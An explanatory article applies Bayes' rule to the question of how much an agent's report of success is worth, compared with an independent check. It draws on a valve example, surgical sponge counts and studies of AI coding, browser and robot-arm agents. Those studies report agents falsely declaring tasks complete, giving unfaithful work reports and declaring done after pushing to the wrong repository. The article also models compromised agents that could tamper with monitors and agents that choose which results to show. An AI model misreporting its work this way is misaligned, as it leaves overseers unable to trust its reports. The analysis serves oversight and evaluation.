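# Checking a reported success through an independent channel

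## The question, and the probability needed to answer it

When one party does a job and another needs to know whether it got done, the easiest evidence to get is usually the first party's own report. An independent check adds an observation of the result itself, made through a channel the first party cannot influence. For example, auditors ask the bank, rather than the company under audit, for the company's account balance, and engineers put a gauge on a pipe instead of relying on the position of the switch.

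The subject has drawn fresh attention since language models began to work as agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks and then report on them. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses the term "false success" for a claim of completion that the state of the system contradicts. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the AI company Anthropic now scores "false completion claims" in its models' system cards. The reasoning is much older than these programs and applies equally to a human worker, such as a plumber, who reports that a job is done.

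### A valve, a log and a flow meter

An observer tells an agent to close a valve on a water pipe, and the agent later reports that the valve is closed. The observer is in another building and cannot see the valve. They can check the agent's log of its own actions, or a flow meter farther down the pipe that shows whether water is still moving. The agent may be a person, a machine or a program. The observer is whoever has to decide whether the job was done.

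Ordinary speech blurs the distinction between the valve's state, the agent's report and the observer's belief. The valve is open or closed whatever anybody thinks about it. The agent's report is a separate event, which can occur with the valve in either state. The observer's belief comes in degrees and can be reasonable and still wrong. Someone who says "the valve's closed, the operator confirmed it" is inferring the state from the report, and it is easy to miss that step.

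*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) tests whether language-model agents can report their own progress. At each checkpoint, a separate procedure uses only the environment's record to determine which stage the task has actually reached, before anyone opens the model's output. The model's report therefore cannot affect the answer that the researchers later compare it with.

In the valve example, the success condition is "the valve is closed". The observer should fix this condition before the agent acts, because an agent that can define success afterwards will rarely count as having failed. The condition covers only the state of the valve, not the accuracy of the rest of the report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a report on a successful task may still misdescribe what the agent observed or produced. Such errors matter to anyone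 who relies on those details, but they don't change whether the success condition was met.

A read-back is an observation made after the action to learn whether the success condition holds. (In an older sense, it is an instruction repeated aloud.) The channel is the whole path by which the fact reaches the observer, including every device, record and person on it. The log and the meter both offer a read-back, but they differ in who can write to the channel.

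### Bayes' rule in odds form

The observer's belief before a piece of evidence arrives is the prior probability, and the belief after taking it into account is the posterior probability. A probability measures a degree of belief given the evidence, so it can lie between 0 and 1 even though the valve is already either open or shut. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives this standard account for criminal trials, where the disputed event has already either happened or not. Some critics find such numbers arbitrary, but they are less arbitrary where a track record exists. A sensible prior for the valve would start from how often this agent, or agents like it, have managed the job before.

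The arithmetic is easier with odds than with probabilities. The odds of a statement are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 4 to 1 give 4/(1 + 4) = 0.8.

Write H for the success condition and E for some piece of evidence. Bayes' theorem gives the posterior probability of H:

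P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The vertical bar means "given that". The same formula holds for not-H, and dividing the one by the other makes P(E) cancel, which is convenient, because the observer then never has to work out how probable the evidence was overall. What remains is the rule in odds form:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The likelihood ratio, P(E | H) / P(E | not-H), is how many times more probable the evidence is if the job succeeded than if it failed. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of success, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

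*Bayesian Updating* (Orloff and Bloom, 2022), a set of MIT course notes, works through the example of a screening test for a disease that affects 0.5% of the population. The test comes back positive for 99% of people who have the disease and for 2% of people who do not.

- The prior odds are 0.005/0.995, or 1 to 199.
- The likelihood ratio of a positive result is 0.99/0.02, or 49.5.
- The posterior odds are 49.5/199, or about 1 to 4, which is a probability of about 20%.

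The test multiplied the odds that the patient is sick by almost fifty, but the patient is still probably healthy. Someone who saw only the 2% false positive rate might conclude that a patient who tests positive has a 2% chance of being healthy, when the chance is actually 80%. Swapping the two directions of a conditional probability is common enough in court to have a name, the prosecutor's fallacy.

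Another of their examples, taken from a textbook by David MacKay, shows that evidence can fit a hypothesis perfectly and still fail to support it. Two people left blood at the scene of a crime. One trace is type O, which 60% of the population has, and the other is type AB, which 1% has. Oliver, a suspect, is type O. If he was there with one unknown person, the chance of finding this pair of types is the chance that the unknown person is AB, 0.01. If two unknown people were there instead, the chance is 2 × 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.012. The likelihood ratio is 0.83, so the blood counts slightly in Oliver's favour. For a suspect of type AB, the same traces give a ratio of 50. Similarly, a report of success fits a success perfectly, but how strongly it supports one depends on how often the same report would appear after a failure.

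### Two witnesses

The relationship between two pieces of evidence determines whether the observer can validly multiply the odds by both likelihood ratios.

A driver may have run a red light, and two strangers on opposite corners saw what happened. Each will say "he ran it" with probability 0.8 if he did and 0.2 if he did not (the numbers are invented), so each "he ran it" has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the odds start even, the first such statement raises them to 4 to 1, or 80%, and the second raises them to 16 to 1, or 94%.

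The multiplication is sound because the witnesses' statements are conditionally independent. Once it is settled whether the driver ran the light, learning what one witness said gives no further help in predicting the other:

P(second says so | first says so, he ran it) = P(second says so | he ran it)

and the same holds if he did not run it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* puts this by saying that the fact "screens off" each testimony from the other.

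The word "conditionally" matters because the two statements are not unconditionally independent. Anyone who hears one witness say "he ran it" should expect the other to say so too, because both are responding to the same event. Orloff and Bloom illustrate this with a drawer of five dice that have 4, 6, 8, 12 and 20 sides. Someone picks a die at random and rolls it twice. A 7 on the first roll raises the chance of an 11 on the second from 2.7% to 3.7%, because it rules out the two smallest dice. If the observer already knows which die it is, the 7 doesn't change the chance of an 11.

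If the witnesses talk before anyone questions them, and the more hesitant one agrees to repeat whatever the other says, the second "he ran it" is certain to follow the first, whether or not the driver ran the light. The second statement's likelihood ratio, given the first, is therefore 1, and the observer should stay at 80% after hearing both.

Most real dependence falls between these cases, and sources can be dependent without talking to each other. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) describes two friends who each predict a thunderstorm. The first prediction raises the listener's probability of a storm from 50% to 68%. The second should raise it to 82% if the friends relied on different weather reports, but only to 76% if they relied on the same one. The second prediction therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2.1 when the friends' evidence is separate and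 about 1.5 when it is shared.

Multiplying probabilities can do harm when the events may not be independent. At the trial of Sally Clark, whose two infant sons had died, a paediatrician testified that the chance of one sudden infant death in a family like hers was 1 in 8,543, and he squared this to get about 1 in 73 million for two. Genetic or environmental causes may well make a second death more likely after a first, so he had no good basis for squaring the figure. The jury convicted her, and an appeal court later overturned the conviction.

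Conditional independence has to cover slightly more for the valve than it does for witnesses. A channel is independent if, given the state of the valve, its reading depends neither on the agent's report nor on whether something is wrong with the agent. Without the second condition, an agent could tamper with both the meter and the report, and the observer could no longer treat them as independent evidence, just as with two witnesses who had talked to each other.

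### What "compromised" means

An agent is compromised if it reports success whether or not it succeeded, whatever the cause. It could be a bribed operator, a control system that an intruder has taken over, a contractor paid per completed job, or a relay stuck in the position that lights the "closed" lamp.

Intent is left out partly because the behaviour often does not reveal it. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) studied agents that move and act in an environment and must report when they finish. Some reported success after making no progress. They may have misjudged the state of the task or used the report as a default way to end the episode, and the paper's test could not distinguish between these explanations. In other cases the cause lies outside the agent. In a trial from *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), the model Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted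 a return for an online order, received a forged success response that the experimenters had placed in the network layer, and declared the job finished without checking the order's status. The model needed no motive to report falsely. Overclaiming does not seem to require outside pressure either, since the agents in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* overclaimed without being pressured or instructed to lie.

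This definition groups together things that an observer will want to separate later, such as a saboteur and a stuck relay, since only the saboteur might go on to tamper with the flow meter. This difference does not matter for judging the report alone.

Trust, written t, is the observer's probability that the agent is not compromised. "Honest" is short for "not compromised" and, again, implies nothing about the agent's character. Trust differs from confidence that the valve is closed, because an honest agent can try to close it and fail.

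### The numbers

The valve example uses these values throughout. They are stipulations, chosen to keep the arithmetic short.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Trust: probability that the agent is honest (t) | 0.90 |
| Honest agent closes the valve | 0.80 |
| Honest agent reports success after closing it | 1.00 |
| Honest agent reports success after failing to close it | 0.05 |
| Compromised agent closes the valve | 0 |
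| Compromised agent reports success | 1.00 |
| Flow meter confirms "closed" when the valve is closed | 0.95 |
| Flow meter confirms "closed" when the valve is open | 0.02 |

Before any report arrives, the observer's prior probability that the valve is closed is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.72, or odds of about 2.6 to 1.

The example assumes that a compromised agent never closes the valve. This is the worst case, because the definition only requires that the agent's report would be the same whether or not it closed the valve. The example also assumes that an honest agent reports only 5% of its failures as successes, which is generous. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* tested agents on AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks in personal apps, and found false success in 75.8% of the failures of agent designs that give an explicit signal of completion. Those agents were not sorted into honest and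 compromised, so this figure does not replace the 5%, but anyone applying the example to current software should probably raise the 5%.

The meter's two rates are what medicine calls a true positive rate and a false positive rate. Dividing the first by the second, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) does for diagnostic tests, gives a "closed" reading a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.02 = 47.5. The rates are assumed to be the same for an honest agent and a compromised one. This depends on the plumbing and wiring, so an observer at a real plant would have to check it.

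### The claim

The claim to be tested has two halves.

1. An independent reading defeats a false report. If the agent reports the valve closed and it is open, a reading from the flow meter will usually bring the observer to believe that it is open, and the agent can do nothing to prevent this.
2. Trust does not defeat a false report. Raising t, however good the grounds for it, gives the observer no protection on the occasions when the report is false.

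The danger in both halves is false confirmation, which happens when evidence that would have appeared even if the job had not been done makes the observer more confident that it was. The first half would fail if the agent could reach the meter, or if the meter erred so often that its readings barely changed the odds. The second would fail if a more trusting observer, given only a false report, ended up less convinced by it than a wary one.

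## What a report of success is worth as evidence

The numbers assumed for the valve determine exactly how much a report of success should change the observer's belief. In 1,000 such jobs, honest agents would do 900 and compromised agents would do 100.

| What happens | Jobs in 1,000 | The agent reports |
|---|---|---|
| Honest agent closes the valve | 720 | success |
| Honest agent fails and admits it | 171 | failure |
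| Honest agent fails and reports success | 9 | success |
| Compromised agent leaves the valve open | 100 | success |

An observer who hears "the valve is closed" knows that this job is one of the 829 that end in a report of success. The valve is closed in 720 of them, so the observer's belief should rise from 0.72 to 720/829, or 0.869. The same calculation in probabilities is:

- closed, with a report of success: 0.9 × 0.8 × 1.00 = 0.72
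- open, with a report of success: 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1.00 × 1.00 = 0.109

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report if the valve is closed divided by its probability if the valve is open. The first probability is 1. The second is 0.109/0.28 = 0.389, where 0.28 is the prior probability that the valve is open. The ratio is therefore 1/0.389, or about 2.57, and it raises the odds that the valve is closed from 2.57 to 1 to 6.6 to 1. The ratio matches the prior odds only by coincidence.

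The report lowers the probability that the valve is open from 28% to 13%. Whether 13% is low enough depends on what would happen if the valve were open.

A report of failure would be much stronger evidence than a report of success. All 171 failure reports in the example come from jobs in which the valve is open, so an observer who hears one can be certain that it is open. That certainty comes from the example's round numbers, which include no agent that closes the valve and then reports failure, but the difference in strength between the two kinds of report is similar with real agents.

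### The ceiling

Only 9 of the 109 false reports are honest mistakes. If the honest agent never mistook a failure for a success, the odds would be 0.72/0.1, or 7.2 to 1. The observer's belief would then be 0.878, an increase of less than one percentage point.

In general, the odds after a report of success cannot exceed

P(job done) / P(agent compromised and job not done)

because a compromised agent's false reports remain however careful the honest agent becomes. (Raising t would lift this limit, but an observer who hears a false report is no safer for having trusted the agent more.)

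There is no comparable protection in the other direction. If the honest agent reported 75.8% of its failures as successes, as the agents on AppWorld did, its report would raise the observer's probability of success only from 0.72 to 0.75.

### Repetition and detail

An observer who is uneasy with 0.869 may ask the agent again. A compromised agent will repeat that the valve is closed, and so will an honest agent that closed it. An honest agent that made a mistake will too, unless it checks the valve again. Without a new check, the second report adds no evidence.

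If the honest agent does go back and catches 95% of its remaining mistakes, the 9 false reports fall to about 0.5, and the belief rises to just under 0.878. Further rounds of asking and looking bring the belief closer to the ceiling but never past it.

Detailed reports are harder to assess, because they feel more convincing and sometimes should. If the agent adds that it turned the wheel eleven times and heard the flow stop, the value of that detail depends on how likely a compromised agent would be to give the same account. A stuck relay can light a lamp but can't compose a description, so a good description would rule out the relay. But a dishonest operator can invent the eleven turns, and a language model can easily produce a page of plausible particulars. When a compromised agent would supply the same detail, including it doesn't raise the limit on how strong the report can be as evidence.

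Some reports include evidence that is hard to fake, such as a photograph of a closed valve next to that day's newspaper. This can justify more confidence than the report alone could. But the observer is then relying on the photograph, and should ask who could have altered it.

How much a report covers seems to be a poor guide to whether the work succeeded. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' final messages with logs of their actions across 5,851 sessions with real developers. A typical report referred to about one action in eleven, and a model that saw only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log. Neither figure depended on whether the session later needed human correction. Needing correction is a crude measure of failure, but these results suggest that a developer could not use how much a report left out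 to tell whether a session had gone wrong.

### Updating on what the agent chose to say

Someone who takes a report at face value updates on "the valve is closed", which brings their probability that it is closed to 1. Updating on "the agent said that the valve is closed" brings that probability only to 0.869.

The distinction matters even if the agent never says anything false. Suppose a plumber pressure-tests a soldered joint, and a sound joint passes 90% of the time and a bad joint 20% of the time (the numbers are invented). If the plumber and customer agree on a single test beforehand, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5.

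Now suppose that the plumber may run the test up to five times and will mention only a pass. If the tests err independently, a sound joint is almost certain to pass at least once, and a bad joint has a 67% chance of doing so (1 − 0.8⁵). "The joint passed its pressure test" is still true, but its likelihood ratio has fallen from 4.5 to 1.5. The customer has to know how the plumber decides what to mention, because E in Bayes' rule is "the plumber told me about a pass", and the probability of E depends on that decision.

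A report of success is worthless as evidence if the agent would make it whatever had happened. In a variant of the valve example, a compromised agent closes the valve half the time and always reports success. An observer who knows that the agent is compromised starts at 50% and should stay there after hearing that the valve is closed. The report is true half the time, but it doesn't help the observer tell when.

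If the agent reports every success, all of the report's value comes from the failures it admits. Write a for the share of failures that the agent admits. The likelihood ratio of a report of success is then

1 / (1 − a)

In the valve example, the agents admit 171 of 280 failures, or 61%, which again gives a ratio of 2.57. An agent that admits half its failures has a ratio of 2, and one that admits 90% has a ratio of 10.

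### Measuring the ratio: robot arms and web pages

To estimate *a* for a real agent, someone has to identify the failed jobs without consulting the agent, then count how many of them the agent reported as successes. They should also check that the agent reports its actual successes.

*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested two coding agents that controlled simulated robot arms: Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, and Codex, running GPT-6 Astra. The 30 tasks included seating a graphics card in a motherboard and standing up dominoes so that they would topple onto a bell. Each agent tried each task through 13 different control interfaces. An attempt ended only when the agent declared the task complete, gave up, or ran out of turns or time, even if it had already reached the goal. A separate program scored the outcome from the recorded positions of the objects, and the agent never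 saw the score.

Claude Code declared completion in 82.1% of its failed attempts, and Codex in 70.9%. If both agents also declared completion in every successful attempt, the likelihood ratio of a declaration as evidence of success is 1/0.821 = 1.22 for Claude Code and 1/0.709 = 1.41 for Codex. The ratios are lower if the agents did not declare completion in some successful attempts.

Bai and colleagues do not report how often the agents declared completion when they had succeeded, but their other figures imply it. Claude Code declared completion in 94.6% of attempts, and 26.0% of those declarations were false. False declarations therefore occurred in 24.6% of attempts and true ones in 70.0%. Claude Code falsely declared completion in 82.1% of its failures, so 30.0% of attempts failed and 70.0% succeeded. The success rate equals the rate of true declarations, so Claude Code claimed every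 success. The same calculation gives the same result for Codex, so the ratios of 1.22 and 1.41 hold.

These reports are very weak evidence of success. A declaration of success would move an observer who started at even odds to about 55% for Claude Code and 59% for Codex. An observer who started from the agent's actual success rate would move from 70.0% to 74.0% for Claude Code and from 71.8% to 78.2% for Codex. The absence of a declaration was much more informative, because every attempt without one failed.

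The failures were often visible on camera. For 23 tasks whose outcome shows in a still picture, Bai and colleagues gave the last camera images to GPT-6 Astra in a fresh session. It recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false declarations as failures and 80.9% of Codex's, while confirming at least 95% of each agent's true ones. The agents made most of their false declarations without taking a final look (69.7% for Claude Code, 92.1% for Codex). In one domino task, Codex mentioned in its closing report that a domino had fallen over but still declared the task complete. A report's details are therefore worth reading for signs of failure, although they add little evidence of success.

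A more capable setup may not report more reliably. In one comparison, Claude Code either issued one action at a time or wrote short programs that chained several actions together. Writing programs raised its success rate from 57.8% to 75.6%, but the share of failures that it declared complete also rose, from 71.1% to 86.4%. Even if it reported every success, a report of success was only 1.41 times as likely after a success as after a failure when it issued single actions, and 1.16 times as likely when it wrote programs. With only 38 failures in one group and 22 in the other, this difference could be chance, but it illustrates how a setup's reports can become weaker evidence as its success rate rises. An observer should still believe the program-writing version more often, because it succeeds more often.

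Telling the agent when an individual grasp or placement had failed made little difference. The share of failed attempts it declared complete fell from 87.5% to 81.2%, a difference of one attempt, since each group had 16 failures.

The ratio also seems to depend on the kind of failure. A developer working alone ran browser agents 160 times, on four small web tasks with two models, and compared the final state of each page with a condition fixed in advance. The agents failed but reported success in 91 runs, and admitted failure in none. When the developer ended the session halfway through, so that the login page came back, one of the models admitted failure in 18 of 20 runs. Nobody has replicated this test, and four tasks are too few to give a general rate, but the result is a reason not to assume that a ratio measured on obvious failures holds for subtle ones.

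### Studies that begin with the report

Much of the evidence on false reports comes from researchers collecting reports and checking how many are wrong. This gives the probability that a report is false, but the likelihood ratio depends on the probability that a failure produces a report of success. Confusing the two is the prosecutor's fallacy again, and it can reverse a comparison between agents.

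Suppose one agent fails half of its jobs and admits half of those failures. A third of its reports of success are false, and their likelihood ratio is 2. A second agent fails a tenth of its jobs and never admits it, so a tenth of its reports are false and their likelihood ratio is 1. The second agent's reports are true more often, but an observer who already knows its success rate learns nothing from them.

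*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* is the most careful study of this type in software work. The researchers drew 500 random sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' conversations with coding agents, and took one report from each where they could, leaving 435 reports after exclusions. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the conversation and the record of the agent's actions up to that point, and another verified the judgments. In 162 reports (37%), they found at least one claim that the record contradicted or did not support. Of these, 62 had one such claim, 43 had two, and 57 had three or more.

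The 37% can't be turned into a likelihood ratio, because the researchers sampled reports without sorting the jobs into successes and failures. It also doesn't mean that 37% of the jobs failed, because a successful job can still have an unfaithful report. SWE-chat may under-represent failures, since it may lack sessions whose output the developer abandoned.

In a separate part of the study, the researchers classified 339 claims that the agent conceded were wrong after users challenged them. Overstated success accounted for 69.3% of them. That percentage may not hold for errors that nobody noticed, but the cases show how a report can mislead without inventing anything. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong repository, and the pull request that the user had asked it to update hadn't changed. The tests would have passed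 wherever the agent pushed the code, so their likelihood ratio was 1 for the question of whether it had delivered the changes. Another agent tested a plugin against a simulated client, which took 19 milliseconds, and assured the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung on the user's next try.

The same researchers built a detector that compares each claim with the record of the agent's work. It flagged 87% of the unfaithful claims and about 2% of the faithful ones, so an unflagged claim has a likelihood ratio of 0.978/0.130, or about 7.5, in favour of being faithful. That is much stronger evidence than a bare report. However, "faithful" here means supported by the record, and the annotators used that same record to decide, so a mistake in it could mislead both them and the detector.

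Anyone who estimates a likelihood ratio from a model's verdicts on which claims are true risks counting many false reports as true. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model judge claims this way, then coded 99 of them by hand. They judged that the log supported 36. The model had accepted 66, including 37 of the 63 they rejected, and they drew no conclusions from its verdicts.

*PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (Lei and Lei, 2026) is a much smaller audit of ten announcements that a coordinating agent had fixed some part of a live software platform. Lei and Lei found the described code in the stated file in six cases, and somewhere in the code they searched in eight. The 95% confidence interval for the 60% rate in the stated file runs from 26% to 88%. Lei and Lei also operate the agent they audited, and they inspected the code without running it.

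Their breakdown of the four failures weakens the result further. In two cases the code was in a different file, and in a third it was in a directory that the search didn't cover. They mark the fourth "not reproducible" because the code appears in the file named in the announcement. So the described code existed somewhere in all ten cases. The audit is decent evidence that such announcements can point to the wrong place, but weak evidence that the fixes were missing. It also can't give a likelihood ratio, because it covers only announcements of success.

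### Surgical counts

Operating theatres relied on reports of success long before software agents existed. *Sponges, surgical instruments miscounted in 13% of surgeries* (O'Reilly, 2008) describes how nurses count sponges and instruments at the beginning and end of an operation so that nothing stays inside the patient. When the team calls the final count correct, it is reporting on its own work, whereas the success condition is that nothing has been left behind.

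This report can be wrong even if nobody is compromised. AHRQ PSNet's *Retained surgical items causation and prevention* attributes such errors to the lack of a standard counting method and to having too many items to count safely under most operating-room conditions.

In 2008, Natalia Egorova and colleagues estimated the accuracy of surgical counts using error reports, hospital records and New York cardiac surgery data from 2000 to 2004, according to *Counting surgical sponges and instruments can prevent some being left*. *Counts are good but not enough study finds* reports that the final count showed a discrepancy in 77.2% of the cases with an item left behind (its sensitivity) and was correct in 99.2% of the operations without one (its specificity). A correct count therefore has a probability of 0.992 when nothing was left behind and 0.228 when something was, which gives a likelihood ratio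 of about 4.4.

The 13% in the title of O'Reilly's article comes from another study, which found discrepancies in that share of operations. The figure probably includes discrepancies that the team resolved before the final count, which would reconcile it with a specificity of 99.2%. Even if specificity were 87%, the ratio would only fall to 3.8, so a correct count would be nearly as strong as evidence.

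The miss rate makes a large difference, and other sources put it much higher:

- *Retained surgical sponges* covers 319 sponges left in patients between 2012 and 2017. Staff had performed a count in 247 of these cases and reported it correct in 199, or 81%.
- *The Retained Surgical Sponge* describes a review of 67 malpractice claims, in which the count had been falsely correct in 76% of the surgeries other than vaginal deliveries.
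- Verna Gibbs, a surgeon who founded a national project to prevent such accidents, gives a range of 80% to 100% in OR Manager's *Beyond sponges*.

With a miss rate of 81%, the ratio would be 0.992/0.81, or about 1.2, no better than Claude Code's in the robot tasks.

These case collections probably make counting look less reliable than it is. If a count comes up short and the surgeon finds the sponge before closing, the case is unlikely to reach a malpractice insurer. Egorova's figures can be used to make a rough correction. Discrepancies identified 77% of the items and prevented 54% from being left behind. Out of 100 items, then, about 46 stayed in the patient, and about 23 of those, or 50%, had a correct count. Selection could therefore make a miss rate of 23% look like 50%, but not 80%. The rest of the gap might come from differences between hospitals, from which cases people report or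 sue over, or from an overestimate of sensitivity. These sources can narrow the ratio only to about 1.2 to 4.4. An estimate of the ratio elsewhere should include every failure that existed when the report was made, even those corrected because of the report.

A count that comes up short is much stronger evidence than a correct one. On Egorova's figures, it is about 97 times as likely when something has been left behind as when nothing has (0.772/0.008). Even so, an item is actually in the patient in only 1.6% of discrepancies, because items are so rarely left behind. O'Reilly gives a rate of one in 5,000 operations, and *Anterioposterior Views Coupled With Lateral Views Are the Best* cites estimates for sponges from one in 1,000 to one in 5,500.

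That rarity also makes correct counts look better than they are. At one accident in 5,000 operations, the odds that nothing has been left behind are 4,999 to 1 before anyone counts. A correct count with a ratio of 4.4 raises them to about 22,000 to 1. A hospital that followed up its patients would find that almost every correct count had been right and might credit the counting, although almost every patient would have been safe without it. The odds that the valve had closed were only 2.57 to 1 before any report, so a report as good as Egorova's count would leave an 8% chance that it was still open.

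## Why more trust in the agent does not protect the observer

Most of the false reports in the valve example come from compromised agents, so an observer may hope to solve the problem by finding an agent they can trust more. Suppose they find good grounds for raising t from 0.90 to 0.99. The probabilities behind a report of success are then:

- closed, with a report of success: 0.99 × 0.8 × 1.00 = 0.792
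- open, with a report of success: 0.99 × 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 1.00 × 1.00 = 0.0199

The report now brings the observer's belief that the valve is closed to 0.792/0.8119, or 0.975, instead of 0.869. This is usually an improvement if the agent is honest, but if the agent is compromised, the observer is 97.5% sure that an open valve is closed.

In general, the belief after a report of success is 0.8t / (1 − 0.19t), which increases with t over its whole range.

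| Trust (t) | Belief before the report | Belief after the report | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.400 | 0.442 | 0.042 |
| 0.90 | 0.720 | 0.869 | 0.149 |
| 0.99 | 0.792 | 0.975 | 0.183 |
| 1.00 | 0.800 | 0.988 | 0.188 |

A compromised agent sends the same report in every row. When the report is false, the last column shows the false confirmation, which grows with trust. A more trusting observer therefore ends up at least as convinced by a false report as a wary one, as the second half of the claim requires.

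### Accuracy on average

A trust of 0.99 is accurate if 1% of agents are compromised. In that case, 10,000 jobs produce 8,119 reports of success, of which 7,920 are true and 199 are false. An observer who gives each report a 97.5% chance of being true is right as often as they expect to be. But they also give each of the 199 false reports a 97.5% chance, because they can't tell them from the true ones.

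The effect of a higher t depends on why it rose. If the observer switched to better agents, false reports fall from 109 to about 20 in every 1,000 jobs. This helps because fewer agents are compromised, but the observer is no better at noticing the ones that remain. If only the observer's opinion of the agents changed, all 109 false reports still arrive, and the observer believes each of them more strongly.

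Trust in an agent is usually based on its record of past jobs. The record's reliability depends on whether anyone checked those jobs and who chose which ones to include.

### Records that nobody checked

Suppose an agent has reported success on its last ten jobs and nobody checked any of them. Counting these as ten successes is circular, because it uses the agent's reports to show that they are reliable.

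In the valve example, a run of reported successes counts against the agent. An honest agent reports success on 81% of its jobs (the 80% that it completes, plus 5% of the rest), whereas a compromised agent reports success on all of them. The likelihood ratio of honest to compromised is therefore 0.81 for each reported success and 0.81¹⁰, or about 0.12, for ten in a row. If the agent has been either honest or compromised throughout, ten such reports should lower trust from 90% to 52%. An admitted failure would prove the agent honest in this example, but a real saboteur might occasionally admit a harmless failure to earn trust.

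Observers can reach the opposite conclusion if they assume that an unreliable source answers at random. In a well-known model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a reliable source always tells the truth, and an unreliable one says "yes" with a fixed probability, by default one half, whatever the facts are. With that default, a "yes" raises trust in the source whenever the observer already thought the claim more than 50% likely.

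An observer who applied this idea to the valve would give each report of success a ratio of 0.81/0.5, or 1.62, in favour of honesty. Ten reports would raise trust from 90% to 99.9%, although only the observer's picture of a compromised agent has changed since the earlier calculation. This observer would also trust the agent less for admitting failure. An honest agent admits failure on 19% of its jobs and one that reports by coin flip does so on 50%, so a single admission would cut trust from 90% to 77%.

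Bovens and Hartmann's model can represent the compromised agent correctly, because the user can set the probability of a "yes" to 1. Reports of success then don't raise trust. But an observer has to know that this setting is right, and can't learn that from the reports.

People seem to revise their trust in roughly this way. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch ran an experiment on how people update their beliefs about a claim and its source together, and the results supported Bovens and Hartmann's model.

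Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, used simulations to compare ways of judging a source. An observer can check whether the source's past claims were true, or judge each claim by how well it fits what they already believe. Over ten reports from one source, observers who used the second method formed beliefs about as accurate as those of observers who chose a moderate level of trust and never revised it. Neither group dealt well with a source that consistently said the opposite of the truth. An observer who starts out mildly trusting such a source finds that its reports agree with one another and has no reason to suspect it.

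Feedback about the facts makes this easier. In *Mechanisms of mistrust*, Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge which of two policies, blue or green, was better for an imaginary planet. Participants saw endorsements from several news stations and had to learn how far to rely on each. Some stations were helpful, some were random, some were reliably wrong, and others leaned towards blue. In one version, participants learned the right answer after every round, and in another they got only a noisy clue.

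Participants generally learned to tell the stations apart, but they started by assuming that each station was helpful. When the feedback was noisy, they struggled to notice that one station was biased towards blue. Each expert at the biased station endorsed blue 90% of the time when blue was better and 50% of the time when it wasn't, so an endorsement of blue had a likelihood ratio of only 1.8, compared with 3 at the helpful station. An agent that over-reports success has the same kind of bias, and an observer who rarely finds out what happened may well miss it.

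### Records that somebody checked

Checked successes are much better evidence. In the valve example, a compromised agent never closes the valve, so one checked success proves the agent was honest on that job.

An agent that passes a check could still become compromised afterwards. Suppose that before each new job there is a 1% chance that an honest agent becomes compromised, perhaps because a relay sticks or an intruder gets in. Before counting any new reports, trust would fall to 0.99 on the first job after a check and to 0.99¹⁰, or 0.904, on the tenth, which is about where the valve example started. The number of checks the agent had passed before the last one would make no difference.

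A long record can help the observer estimate the 1%. If the true rate were 1%, an agent would have only a 5% chance of completing 300 jobs uncompromised, so 300 clean checks suggest that the rate is lower. This reasoning works for causes that occur at random and at a steady rate. It doesn't cover an intruder who first targets the plant next week, or an operator who behaves well on unimportant valves and waits for an important one.

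A software agent may also change without anyone intending to make it less trustworthy. A developer can replace the underlying model overnight, and the agent then keeps a reputation based on the old model's performance. Smaller changes may matter too, such as the switch from single actions to short programs in the robot-arm trials.

### Records the agent selects

An agent can also build a misleading record entirely from genuine results. *Keeping in the Dark with Hard Evidence* (Bird and Frug, 2026) models an agent that knows whether it is good or bad and wants an observer to accept it as often as possible. In each period the agent sees two results, each a pass or a fail, and must reveal exactly one. It can't forge results. A contractor who does two jobs a week and must show an inspector one of them would be in this position.

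Suppose that a good agent's jobs pass with probability φ and a bad agent's with probability 1 − φ, where φ is above one half. A good agent that wanted to show as few passes as possible would still have to show one whenever both jobs passed, which happens with probability φ². A bad agent that wanted to show as many as possible could show one unless both jobs failed, and so could do it with probability 1 − φ². The two types can therefore produce identical records if

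φ² ≤ 1 − φ²

that is, if φ is no greater than 1/√2, or about 0.707. Above that value, a long enough record reveals the type whatever the agent does. When the two types' pass rates don't add up to 1, the condition is θ_G² ≤ 1 − (1 − θ_B)², where θ_G and θ_B are the pass rates of the good and bad agent.

| Pass rates of the two types | Passes a good agent can show | Passes a bad agent can show |
|---|---|---|
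| 60% and 40% | 36% to 84% | 16% to 64% |
| 80% and 20% | 64% to 96% | 4% to 36% |

In the first row, both types could show passes half the time, and the observer would then learn nothing from any number of passes. In the second row, the ranges don't overlap.

Bird and Frug describe a strategy in which a good agent can reasonably hide a pass. At first the agent shows a pass whenever it can. As soon as the observer is confident enough to accept it, the agent switches to a pattern that is the same for both types, so the observer's belief stops changing. The good agent gains nothing by showing more passes at that stage, because the observer already accepts it and expects the reports to be uninformative.

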